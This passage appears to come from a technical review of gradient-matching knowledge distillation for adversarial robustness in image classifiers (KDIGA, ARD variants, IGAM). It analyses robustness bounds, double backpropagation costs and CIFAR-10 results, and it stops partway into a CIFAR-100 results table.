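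The definition of a perfect student also contradicts the proof, which requires nonzero weights in the sum. A cross-entropy of zero requires the correct class to have probability 1, which makes every weight zero. Both loss gradients are then zero whatever the Jacobians are, so matching the gradients doesn't constrain the Jacobians. Softmax also never assigns a probability of exactly 1 when the logits are finite, so no real student is perfect in this sense. Leaving out the label term would remove the contradiction, but then the three-class student would count as perfect.

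Matching loss gradients for several labels would repair the proof. The loss gradient for label j minus the one for the correct label y equals J_y − J_j, so a student that matches the teacher's loss gradient for every label also matches the gradients of all the logit differences. In the example, the student's loss gradient for label 3 is −100 and the teacher's is 0, so the penalty would include this mismatch. One label is redundant, because the K loss gradients, weighted by their classes' probabilities, add up to zero. This still takes K − 1 backward passes per model, nearly as many as the full Jacobian. Drawing a random label at each training step would spread these passes over training, much as random projections do in Sobolev training.

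The gradients of logit differences also appear in a robustness guarantee that Hein and Andriushchenko proved in 2017. As *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) explains, any perturbation within the radius that changes a correct prediction must have a size of at least

$$\min_{k \neq y}\; \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla f_y(x') - \nabla f_k(x')\|_1}$$

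The numerator is the correct class's lead over class k. The denominator is the fastest rate at which an attacker can reduce that lead anywhere within the radius. For the three-class student this gives 2.08/100, or 0.0208, exactly the radius at which its prediction changes. The formula treats each wrong class separately, so a falling logit can't cancel a rising one.

The same paper presents the loss gradient's weighting by class probabilities as an advantage for shrinking a model's gradients, because it concentrates the penalty on images near a decision boundary. The weighting is less helpful for copying a teacher, because it also lets the differences cancel.

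### A bound for imperfect students

A trained student never matches its teacher exactly, and real networks are not exactly linear within the attack radius. Lee and colleagues allow for an imperfect match with a bound on the distance between the two models' outputs:

$$\|f_T(x+\delta) - f_S(x+\delta)\| \le \|f_T(x) - f_S(x)\| + \|(J_T(x) - J_S(x))\,\delta\|$$

This bound uses the full Jacobian, so the three-class counterexample does not affect it. But it covers only sufficiently small perturbations and omits the errors of the linear approximation. If two models have the same outputs and Jacobian at x, the right-hand side is zero, although the models can differ near x if they curve differently.

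Proposition 2 in the KDIGA paper includes these errors. It uses a quantity from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, the largest error that the linear approximation of the loss makes within the radius:

$$\gamma(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\,\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}(x) - g(x)\cdot\delta\,\big|$$

Qin and colleagues call this the local linearity measure. It is an error, so a smaller value means a more linear loss.

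The derivation takes a few lines. For each model, write the loss on the perturbed image as the clean loss, plus the change that the gradient predicts, plus a remainder r(δ). Subtracting the teacher's loss from the student's gives

$$\mathrm{CE}_S(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}_T(x+\delta) = \big[\mathrm{CE}_S(x) - \mathrm{CE}_T(x)\big] + (g_S - g_T)\cdot\delta + r_S(\delta) - r_T(\delta)$$

Neither remainder can be larger in size than its model's γ. Taking absolute values therefore gives

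$$\big|\mathrm{CE}_S(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}_T(x+\delta)\big| \le \gamma_S + \gamma_T + \big|\mathrm{CE}_S(x) - \mathrm{CE}_T(x)\big| + \big|(g_S-g_T)\cdot\delta\big|$$

Shao and colleagues replace the difference between the clean losses with their sum. The bound still holds because losses are never negative, but it is looser. If both models have a clean loss of 0.22, the difference adds 0 to the bound, while the sum adds 0.44.

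Unlike Proposition 1, this result requires neither a perfect student nor linear models, and it holds for any distillation method. It also explains the three-class example. The clean losses and loss gradients are equal, so those terms vanish, and the teacher's γ is zero. But the student's loss rises from 0.22 at x to 1.36 at a shift of 8/255, so its γ is 1.13, which is exactly the difference between the two models' losses under attack. The student's logits are linear, but the softmax and the logarithm make its loss nonlinear.

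KDIGA's gradient-matching term reduces the difference between the student's and teacher's gradients at x, and the rest of its objective reduces the clean loss. Neither directly reduces γ_S, the student's linearity error, which also appears in the bound.

### The right norm for the gradient gap

The bound still contains a particular perturbation δ. To cover every perturbation within the radius, Shao and colleagues replace the last term with ε times "a norm" of the gradient difference. The choice of norm depends on the attack. With a limit of ε on each pixel value, the worst perturbation follows the signs of g_S − g_T, as in the fast gradient sign method, so the sizes of all the entries add up:

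$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (g_S - g_T)\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g_S - g_T\|_1$$

The L1 norm is therefore the right one when the attack can change each pixel only by a limited amount. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) uses the same rule to penalise a model's own gradients, with the L1 norm for attacks limited in this way and the L2 norm for attacks limited by the perturbation's L2 length.

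The KDIGA paper, however, reports the L2 norm of the gradient difference, although its experiments limit how much each pixel value can change. For a CIFAR-10 image, the L1 norm of the difference can be anywhere from equal to the L2 norm, when the whole difference falls on one pixel value, to about 55 times as large, when the difference has the same size at every pixel value.

The KDIGA student in that paper has an L2 gap of 0.587, so the term in the bound could be anywhere from 0.018 to 1.02. Multiplying the gap by 8/255 gives only the low end of this range, which makes the term look negligible.

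A small gap between the two models' gradients also means little unless we know how confident the models are. Finlay and Oberman point out that shrinking a model's gradients does not make it more robust if its margin against misclassification shrinks by the same factor. For example, dividing both models' logits by ten also divides the gap between their logit gradients by ten, but the same perturbations still change each model's predictions.

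### What the measured values can certify

An upper bound on the student's loss can certify that its prediction is correct. If the cross-entropy stays below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can be more likely. Above that threshold, the student may misclassify the input.

This check doesn't need the teacher. The bound that Qin and colleagues prove for a single model, together with the L1 norm, gives a sufficient condition for a correct prediction everywhere within the radius:

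$$\mathrm{CE}_S(x) + \epsilon\,\|g_S(x)\|_1 + \gamma_S(x) < \ln 2$$

Finlay and Oberman derive a similar condition, which requires a low clean loss, a small loss gradient and a small linearity error. A student that copies a robust teacher's outputs and loss gradients at x has the same clean loss and loss gradient as the teacher there, but its linearity error may not be small.

Shao and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The models are MobileNetV2 networks, and the teacher is the WideResNet trained with TRADES. KDIGA-ARD_C combines ARD with gradient matching on clean images, and KDIGA-ARD_A matches gradients on perturbed images instead.

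| Training method | γ at 4/255 | γ at 8/255 | Clean loss | L2 gradient gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 12.413 | 21.691 | 0.364 | 4.099 |
| Ordinary distillation | 5.960 | 10.286 | 0.218 | 1.958 |
| KDIGA | 2.561 | 4.914 | 0.235 | 0.587 |
| ARD | 1.326 | 3.034 | 0.261 | 0.569 |
| KDIGA-ARD_C | 1.081 | 2.421 | 0.228 | 0.339 |
| KDIGA-ARD_A | 1.107 | 2.442 | 0.285 | 0.377 |

All these linearity errors are too large to certify a typical prediction. The KDIGA student's clean loss of 0.235 leaves about 0.46 for the other two terms before the bound reaches 0.69, but its linearity error at 8/255 is more than ten times that 0.46. Even the smallest linearity error at this radius, 2.421, is above ln 10, or about 2.30. A ten-class model with a loss above 2.30 gives the correct class a probability below one tenth, so it must misclassify the image. The bound therefore can't rule out losses that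 guarantee misclassification. At 4/255, every linearity error is still above 0.69. Individual images may have much smaller linearity errors, since the table summarises many images.

The full bound in Proposition 2 is even larger than the table's values, which omit the teacher's linearity error γ. The small errors that Lee and colleagues found in robust teachers do not show how large γ is, because they measured logits under random noise, while γ concerns the loss under the worst perturbation.

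Bounds on gradients can also be loose for recent, much larger models. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* derives a bound for the gradients computed through a distilled image generator. The paper says the bound identifies the right sources of error but is not quantitatively tight at the current quality of distillation. It also notes that current distillation training controls the output error but does not guarantee the same for the Jacobian.

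Other training methods can make γ much smaller. Qin and colleagues measured it for perturbations of up to 8/255 while adversarially training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. It was around 10 when they trained against PGD with one or two steps, and around 0.1 with four or more. The comparison with the MobileNetV2 students is only approximate, because they used training images and a larger network, but an error of 0.1 would be small enough to certify some predictions.

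A training loss can also penalise γ directly. Qin and colleagues penalised both γ and the change in loss that the gradient predicts. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, a WideResNet trained this way had 52.81% robust accuracy, compared with 49.79% after adversarial training. A distillation loss could include the same penalty on the student's γ, which would address the part of the bound that gradient matching does not control.

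Even a small measured γ would not certify robustness. γ is the maximum over all perturbations within the radius, and Qin and colleagues searched for it with 50 steps of PGD, which can only underestimate it.

Finlay and Oberman estimated the linearity error from sampled perturbations and used it to calculate an upper limit of 55.30% on a CIFAR-10 model's error rate at 8/255. Their attacks produced an error rate of 58.69%. They attribute such failures to the difficulty of estimating the linearity error and describe their bounds as heuristic. A cruder bound, based on the largest gradient over all inputs, was valid but useless because it allowed a 100% error rate at every radius.

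The measurements are more useful for comparing methods. From ordinary distillation to KDIGA, ARD and the combined methods, γ at 8/255 falls while robust accuracy under PGD rises from 5.97% to 27.50%. The two combined methods reverse this order between themselves, but their values of γ are almost the same. The gradient gap separates the methods less well, and is slightly smaller for ARD than for KDIGA, although ARD has no gradient term. Adversarial training on the teacher's outputs can therefore align the gradients about as well as matching them explicitly. A comparison of so few models cannot separate the effects of gradient alignment and linearity, because most of the methods that improve one also improve the other.

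The ranking also seems to fail for one pair in the workshop version. A KDIGA student trained with different settings has 25.35% robust accuracy under PGD, more than ARD's 20.73%, even though its listed linearity error is still higher. The table of linearity errors is identical to the one in the original paper, so Shao and colleagues may not have measured the new student's error.

The new student's PGD score may also overstate its robustness. Qin and colleagues link a strongly nonlinear loss to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make an attack fail even though adversarial examples exist. Shao and colleagues report in the same workshop version that KDIGA alone protects students only against first-order attacks such as PGD and leaves them vulnerable to AutoAttack.

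## Matching gradients directly by backpropagating twice

The most direct way to align two models' gradients is to compute both and penalise the difference. KDIGA applies this idea to the loss gradient. For a training image x with label y, the student minimises

$$L_{KDIGA} = \lambda_{CE}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \lambda_{KL}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x)\,\|\,p_S^\tau(x)\big) + \lambda_G\,\|g_S(x) - g_T(x)\|_2$$

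The label term and the KL term make up the ordinary distillation loss. KDIGA adds the L2 distance between the student's and the teacher's loss gradients at x. Training uses only clean images, not adversarial examples.

### One training step

Shao and colleagues repeat these steps for every batch:

1. Run the images through both models to get their class probabilities.
2. Compute each model's cross-entropy for the true labels, and the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
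3. Backpropagate each cross-entropy to the pixels, which gives g_S and g_T.
4. Compute the L2 distance between g_S and g_T.
5. Add the student's cross-entropy, the KL divergence and the gradient distance, each multiplied by its weight.
6. Differentiate this sum with respect to the student's weights and update them.

The teacher's weights never change, so g_T is a fixed target for each image. If training always used the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, an engineer could compute the targets once and store them in about 0.6 gigabytes. With random crops or flips, the teacher has to process each new version of an image.

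The student's gradient is harder to deal with because it depends on the weights that step 6 updates. Differentiating the distance therefore means differentiating a gradient, which is called double backpropagation. Libraries such as PyTorch don't keep the information this requires unless the programmer requests it. Without that information, the distance is treated as a constant in the loss. The program still runs and outputs the distance, but the gradient term has no effect on the weights.

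### Double backpropagation

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on new data. They added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual loss, so that small changes to an input would not change the output. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same idea against adversarial examples, with the loss

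$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda\,\|g(x)\|_2^2$$

This penalty shrinks the student's loss gradient towards zero, whereas KDIGA pulls it towards the teacher's. If the teacher is so confident that its own loss gradient is almost zero, the two penalties have nearly the same target.

A model with a single weight shows what the extra differentiation involves. The input is one number, x = 1, and there are two classes. The correct class has the logit wx, and the other logit is always 0. The teacher has w = 1 and the student starts at w = 3. With p for the probability of the correct class,

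$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}, \qquad g = -w\,(1-p)$$

The student's probability is 0.953, so its loss gradient is −3 × 0.047, or −0.142. The teacher's probability is 0.731 and its loss gradient is −0.269. The gradients differ by 0.127, and the square of that difference is 0.016.

To reduce the gap, training needs to know how g_S changes with w. The weight affects g_S in two ways, as the factor in front and through the probability p:

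$$\frac{\partial g_S}{\partial w} = -(1-p) + w\,x\,p\,(1-p) = -0.047 + 0.136 = 0.088$$

The derivative of the squared gap is 2 × 0.127 × 0.088, or 0.022, which is positive, so gradient descent lowers w towards the teacher's value. KDIGA uses the unsquared distance, whose derivative is 0.088. Unlike the derivative of the squared gap, this one does not shrink as the gap closes.

The same thing happens in every layer of a deep network. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, treats the forward pass and the backward pass that produces g as one network of twice the depth. Double backpropagation is then ordinary backpropagation through this longer network, first through the backward half and then through the forward half. Each layer's weights receive a contribution from both halves.

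### Why the output terms are still needed

As w falls from 3, the student's gradient matches the teacher's at about w = 1.6, well before w reaches the teacher's weight, so matching the gradient alone would not make this student a copy of the teacher.

| Student's w | Probability of the correct class | Loss gradient | Gradient gap | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.142 | 0.127 | 0.273 |
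| 1.6 | 0.83 | −0.269 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| 1.28 | 0.78 | −0.278 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.269 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At w = 1.6 the student is more sensitive to its input than the teacher, but it is also more confident, and the two effects cancel in the loss gradient. The KL divergence is still above zero at that point. The gradient gap and the divergence are both zero only at w = 1.

The KL term is also needed when the student starts out overconfident. At w = 10, the derivative of the gradient distance is only 0.0004, because the student's loss is almost flat and stays that way after a small change in w. The derivative of the KL divergence is 0.27, so the KL term causes nearly all of the change in w until the student becomes less confident.

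The label term instead favors a larger w, since increasing w always lowers the cross-entropy. With weights of 0.5 on both the label and teacher terms, the ordinary distillation loss is smallest at w = 1.86. Adding the gradient distance with a weight of 1 moves the minimum to w = 1.6, where the student matches the teacher's loss gradient but not its probabilities.

### ReLU networks

Double backpropagation works even in ReLU networks. The second derivatives of their logits with respect to the input are zero almost everywhere, but double backpropagation uses a mixed derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights.

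A single ReLU unit with output v · max(0, ux + b) has slope vu in x when ux + b is above zero. Small changes to x or the bias b leave this slope unchanged, but changing u or v alters it, so training can adjust the slope through these weights.

Etmann shows that penalizing the gradients of the logits trains a whole ReLU network's weights but does not update its biases. KDIGA's loss gradient also depends on the class probabilities, which the biases influence, so its gradient term does update the biases.

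The slope can also jump from vu to 0 if an update pushes ux + b below zero, and the derivative does not predict this. Etmann argues that these jumps matter little in practice because training averages the penalty over a batch. Each image adds its own jumps, but each jump becomes a smaller part of the total. He demonstrated this smoothing on a tiny network fitted to a sine curve.

The jumps are a more serious problem for robustness, because an attack can move an image out of the linear piece where the gradients match. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) makes a similar objection to double backpropagation in general, which is that the penalty constrains the model only very near the training examples and so is not enough of a defence by itself. There is evidence that it helps when combined with adversarial training.

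### Time and memory

Etmann counts the linear operations in each training step, which take most of the time in a convolutional network. A network of L layers needs 2L − 1 of them in ordinary training and 4L − 1 with double backpropagation (35 and 71 for 18 layers). The count excludes the final calculation of the weight updates, which also roughly doubles because each layer contributes twice. Memory use grows by a similar factor because the program has to keep intermediate values from both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

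Penalising the full Jacobian takes far more operations than matching a single vector, as KDIGA does. Etmann reduced the number by about a third for ReLU networks by summing the contributions of all K classes before the last pass, which then runs only once. That leaves 2L − 1 + 2KL operations for L layers, or 395 for 18 layers and ten classes. He derived the method for a penalty on the Jacobian's size, but it also works for the difference between the student's and teacher's Jacobians, because the teacher's is constant.

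Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation unsuitable for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They compute the direction d of the loss gradient, scale it to length 1, and treat it as fixed. They then compare the loss at two points a small distance h apart:

$$\|g(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\mathrm{CE}(x+hd) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

This shortcut takes two ordinary rounds of backpropagation. It was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on the CIFAR-10 networks tested, but only about 10% faster on much smaller networks for handwritten digits. Even with the shortcut, the penalty raised training time on CIFAR-10 from 2.06 hours to about 5.2 hours, compared with 12.1 hours for adversarial training at a radius of 8/255.

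Their 2019 judgement about large networks now looks too pessimistic. Shao and colleagues used double backpropagation to train students as large as ResNet101 on ImageNet with four graphics cards, although they stopped after 50 epochs to save computation.

They also say that KDIGA takes less compute than ARD, but give no training times. The number of passes through the student supports this. Ten steps of PGD take ten forward and ten backward passes before ARD begins its weight update, while a whole KDIGA step takes four passes. But KDIGA also needs a backward pass through the teacher, which ARD does not. In the CIFAR-10 experiments the teacher had 48 million parameters and the student 2 million, so that pass may offset a good part of the saving.

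### Training settings

Shao and colleagues used these settings in the original paper:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the labels and on the teacher's outputs | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Weight on the gradient distance | 10/B | 1,000/B |
| Batch size B | 125 | 128 |
| Epochs | 200 | 50 |
| Learning rate, training from scratch | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, fine-tuning | not used | 0.00001 |
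| Epochs at which the learning rate falls tenfold | 100, 150 | 20, 30, 40 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Training used stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9. The lower learning rate is for a vision transformer that already had good clean accuracy before distillation. At 0.1, training could quickly overwrite what such a model has learned.

The gradient weight is the hardest setting to reproduce, because the paper doesn't specify whether the distance is a sum or an average over the batch. If it is a sum, dividing by the batch size B turns it into an average, so each CIFAR-10 image's gap has an effective weight of 10, and the trained student's gap of 0.587 would add 5.9 to the loss. If it is already an average, the weight is only 0.08 and the same gap would add 0.05. The label term adds about 0.12. When reimplementing KDIGA, it is therefore safer to print the size of each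 term than to copy the coefficient.

In the workshop version, Shao and colleagues used a gradient weight of 1/B, a tenth of the original paper's, and trained for 150 epochs. The student's robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 25.35%, compared with 17.81% in the original paper. Because they changed both the weight and the training schedule, it is unclear which change mattered. The student's clean accuracy is 93.03% in both versions, which also makes the improvement harder to interpret, because two separate training runs would rarely agree to the second decimal.

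### Combining gradient matching with ARD

KDIGA can also supplement adversarial distillation. Shao and colleagues defined two combinations, both of which search, as ARD does, for a perturbation δ that raises the student's loss.

KDIGA-ARD_C keeps ARD's objective and aligns the gradients on the clean image:

$$\lambda_{CE}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \lambda_{KL}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x)\,\|\,p_S^\tau(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda_G\,\|g_S(x) - g_T(x)\|_2$$

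KDIGA-ARD_A aligns both the outputs and the gradients on the perturbed image:

$$\lambda_{CE}\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \lambda_{KL}\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^\tau(x+\delta)\,\|\,p_S^\tau(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda_G\,\|g_S(x+\delta) - g_T(x+\delta)\|_2$$

The terms of KDIGA-ARD_C conflict slightly. The KL term, taken from ARD, trains the student to be flat around x, but the gradient term trains it to match the teacher's slope there, which isn't zero even for a robust teacher. In KDIGA-ARD_A, both terms train the student to match the teacher at the same point. The teacher must then process a new perturbed image at every step, so its gradients cannot be stored in advance.

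The two objectives differ both in the teacher's target output and in where the gradients are compared, so a difference in their results cannot be attributed to one change or the other. Shao and colleagues also tried other variants and saw no notable differences.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The original 2021 experiments distilled the WideResNet trained with TRADES into a MobileNetV2. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, in percent.

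| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92 | 82.36 | 79.35 | 72.28 | 56.68 |
| Student, no teacher | 91.82 | 7.43 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56 | 42.74 | 24.63 | 12.55 | 5.97 |
| KDIGA | 93.03 | 60.68 | 44.49 | 30.16 | 17.81 |
| ARD | 91.65 | 80.35 | 68.34 | 49.49 | 20.73 |
| KDIGA-ARD_C | 92.22 | 83.29 | 71.76 | 53.46 | 25.85 |
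| KDIGA-ARD_A | 90.67 | 81.82 | 70.57 | 52.58 | 27.50 |

Adding the gradient term to ordinary distillation tripled robust accuracy at 8/255 without lowering clean accuracy. KDIGA and ARD are three points apart at 8/255, so Shao and colleagues' description of their robustness as comparable is fair there, but ARD is about 20 points ahead at 1/255 and 24 at 2/255.

Matched gradients should help most at small radii, where the first-order approximation is most accurate, yet the KDIGA student loses about a third of its correct answers at a radius of 1/255, while the teacher loses only 3%. The average remaining gradient gap of 0.587 is too small to explain this, because it can change the loss by at most 0.13 at that radius, and a wrong answer requires a loss of at least 0.69. Some images may have much larger gaps, but the more likely explanation is that the student's loss curves sharply very close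 to the image. This is consistent with its linearity error at 4/255, which is about twice that of the ARD student.

Both combinations beat ARD at every radius in the table, by 5.1 and 6.8 points at 8/255. Aligning gradients on clean images works better than aligning on perturbed images up to 4/255, but worse from 5/255 upwards. Aligning on perturbed images also gives slightly lower clean accuracy. KDIGA-ARD_C is more accurate than the teacher at 1/255, mainly because its clean accuracy is seven points higher.

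These comparisons are limited because Shao and colleagues kept the weight on the labels at 0.5 for every method. They acknowledge that ARD is more robust with no label term, though its clean accuracy is then much lower. The workshop version also lists a MobileNetV2, adversarially trained without a teacher, that has 46.90% robust accuracy and 80.50% clean accuracy. Every student in the table is far less robust than that model. The results support gradient matching when clean accuracy must stay above 90%, but they don't show that it improves ARD at its most robust setting. In later comparisons, direct matching added little to strong adversarial distillation.

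The PGD scores for KDIGA without adversarial training are also doubtful. In the workshop version, Shao and colleagues used each KDIGA student as the teacher for the next round, starting with a normally trained MobileNetV2. That initial teacher had 0.00% robust accuracy, but its student had 32.98% under PGD. The sixth student had 50.77%, with 94.43% clean accuracy. The students can't have inherited this robustness from the initial teacher. A confident teacher's loss gradients are close to zero, so the students may have learned to have small gradients at the training images, which makes PGD less effective.

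To make the students resist AutoAttack as well, they added a single fast-gradient-sign step to training. It needs little extra computation because KDIGA has already computed the input gradient. The step perturbs the images, and the student matches the teacher's outputs and gradients only on the perturbed images. After 15 epochs with a different robust WideResNet as the teacher, a PreActResNet18, a mid-sized residual network, had 41.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 75.54% clean accuracy. They don't report an otherwise identical student trained without the gradient term, so the improvement may come from the perturbed images rather than gradient alignment.

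## Matching gradients with a discriminator network

KDIGA compares the student's gradient with the teacher's one pixel value at a time. In *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, Chan, Tay and Ong also check whether the student's gradients as a whole look like a robust model's. Their method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), trains a discriminator network to tell the two models' gradients apart, and trains the student to produce gradients that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's. "Adversarial" here refers to training the student and discriminator against each other. The student trains only on clean images.

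### Image-like gradients in robust models

The method builds on an observation by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). When they displayed loss gradients as images, the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other recognisable features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. They suggested that adversarial training makes a model insensitive to small changes that people also ignore, so it relies more on the features people use. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) attributes the effect to adversarial training keeping gradients closer to the set of realistic images.

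Much of the early evidence was visual. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory, and the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that claims that robust models align with human perception rest mostly on visualizations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) later measured this alignment on CIFAR-10 by comparing input gradients with separate estimates of how to make each image more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell, so a model with more image-like gradients isn't always more robust.

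IGAM depends on the reverse relationship, that giving a model image-like gradients makes it robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without a robust teacher. They trained classifiers on clean images and added a penalty when a class's gradient pointed away from a target direction. The targets came from a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate how to change an image to look more like a given class.

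A ResNet18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 23.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.00% after ordinary training and 37.59% after adversarial training. A cruder target, the direction from the image to the average image of its class, gave 11.24%. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.53% at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) also found that aligning gradients with image edges improves robustness on the full ImageNet dataset. Image-like gradients can therefore produce real robustness, though on CIFAR-10 much less than adversarial training does.

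### The two training phases

IGAM starts with a teacher adversarially trained on a source task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The teacher's output layer has the wrong classes for the target task, so Chan and colleagues replace it and train the new layer on clean target-task images for 5 to 10 epochs. They keep the earlier layers frozen during this training to preserve the robust features, then freeze the new layer too.

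In the second phase, the student and the discriminator train against each other. The discriminator D receives a loss gradient, without the image, and outputs the probability that it came from the teacher. The student minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(p_S(x), y) + \lambda_{adv}\big[\log D(g_T(x)) + \log(1 - D(g_S(x)))\big] + \lambda_{diff}\,\|g_S(x) - g_T(x)\|_2^2$$

The cross-entropy trains the student to classify clean images. The bracket is the adversarial term, which the discriminator is trained to maximise. The student can change only the second logarithm, which falls as the discriminator becomes more likely to classify the student's gradient as the teacher's. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two models' gradients, it outputs 1/2 and the bracket equals −log 4, or about −1.39. The last term is the squared difference between the two models' gradients on the same image. Both gradient terms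 require double backpropagation.

Chan and colleagues prove that, with an optimal discriminator, the adversarial term reaches its minimum when the gradients match. But it can also reach this minimum when they don't. Suppose the teacher's gradients are a for one image and b for another, and the student's are swapped. The discriminator receives the same two gradients from each model, so it can't distinguish the models even though both of the student's gradients are wrong. The squared difference penalises this mismatch.

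IGAM's loss has no term for the teacher's outputs. This makes sense for a teacher trained on another task, since it may classify the new images badly. But without such a term, a student can match the teacher's gradients and still respond differently to perturbations, as in the single-weight example for KDIGA.

### Teachers that take images of another size

The source and target tasks may also use images of different sizes. Chan and colleagues convert each target image x into an input x′ = Ax + b of the size the teacher accepts, where the matrix A and the vector b define the conversion. They then backpropagate through the conversion to the original pixels:

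$$g_T(x) = A^\top \nabla_{x'} \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x'), y)$$

The resulting gradient has one entry for each pixel value of the student's image, whatever size the teacher takes.

Resizing shrinks an image by averaging blocks of pixels, or enlarges it by interpolating between pixels. Cropping keeps only the centre of a large image. Padding surrounds a small image with zeros, placing the image in the centre or at a random position. Chan and colleagues also tried enlarging images with a transposed convolution layer, which they trained together with the teacher's new output layer.

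When a teacher for 28×28 images processes the centre of a 32×32 image, the pixels outside the crop cannot affect its output, so its gradient is exactly zero at 240 of the 1,024 pixel positions. The discriminator could identify the teacher from this border alone, without learning what the teacher's gradients look like elsewhere. Chan and colleagues therefore trim both models' gradients to the cropped area before passing them to the discriminator.

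Shrinking an image by averaging leaves a subtler pattern in the teacher's gradients, which are the same for all four pixels in a 2×2 block. Both gradient terms therefore reward the student for reproducing this pattern.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 student was a WideResNet trained for 200 epochs. One teacher was a small network with two convolutional layers, adversarially trained on MNIST digits. The others were WideResNets adversarially trained on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64×64 images in 200 classes. For comparison, Chan and colleagues adversarially trained the student's network from scratch with seven-step PGD. They also tested weight transfer, in which they kept a robust network from the source task and trained only a new output layer for 100 epochs.

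The table gives accuracy in percent. FGSM is the one-step fast gradient sign method, and the other attack columns are labeled by their number of PGD steps. Every attack has a radius of 8/255. A dash marks a test that the paper does not report.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transferred weights, MNIST | 33.4 | 1.51 | 0.44 | 0.12 | – |
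| IGAM, MNIST | 93.6 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 43.5 | – |
| Transferred weights, Tiny-ImageNet | 77.2 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, resizing | 88.7 | 54.0 | 52.5 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, centre padding | 87.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, random padding | 88.3 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| IGAM, Tiny-ImageNet, transposed convolution | 93.2 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 32.4 | 18.7 |
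| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

With resizing, the IGAM student came within 2.3 points of adversarial training under 100-step PGD and had slightly higher clean accuracy. It was also almost twice as robust as the network with transferred weights. Chan and colleagues suggest that the transfer network does worse because its frozen layers cannot learn new features, whereas training can update all of an IGAM student's weights.

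Scores from attacks with few steps are less reliable. The student that used a transposed convolution looked more robust than the adversarially trained network at five steps, but its score fell from 58.8% to 18.7% at 100 steps. The student with the MNIST teacher had lost 20 points by 20 steps, the most reported for it, so its true robustness is probably well below 43.5%. The student with random padding did worse under the one-step attack than under five-step PGD, which should be stronger. These patterns can indicate gradient masking.

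It is also unclear what the student learned from the MNIST teacher. The network with transferred MNIST weights is essentially the same teacher with a longer-trained output layer, and PGD reduces its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.4% to almost zero, so the student can't have inherited resistance on these images from the teacher. The gradient terms may instead have changed the student's loss in a way that weakens PGD, as with KDIGA students of a non-robust teacher.

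Chan and colleagues explain the transfer with a theorem that Etmann and three co-authors published in 2019. Let h be the gradient of the difference between a model's two highest logits, and let ρ(x) be the size of the perturbation that would change its prediction according to the first-order approximation. Then, for a positive constant C,

$$\rho(x) \le \frac{|x\cdot h|}{\|h\|_2} + \frac{C}{\|h\|_2}$$

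The first term grows as the gradient aligns with the image. Chan and colleagues argue that matching the teacher's gradients transfers its high upper limit on robustness to the student. But a student can have a high limit and still change its prediction after a tiny perturbation, so the theorem does not guarantee that robustness transfers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the limit isn't tight and that the loss gradients IGAM matches only approximate h.

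### Results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The CIFAR-100 student was the same kind of WideResNet, with teachers from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks again had a radius of 8/255.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
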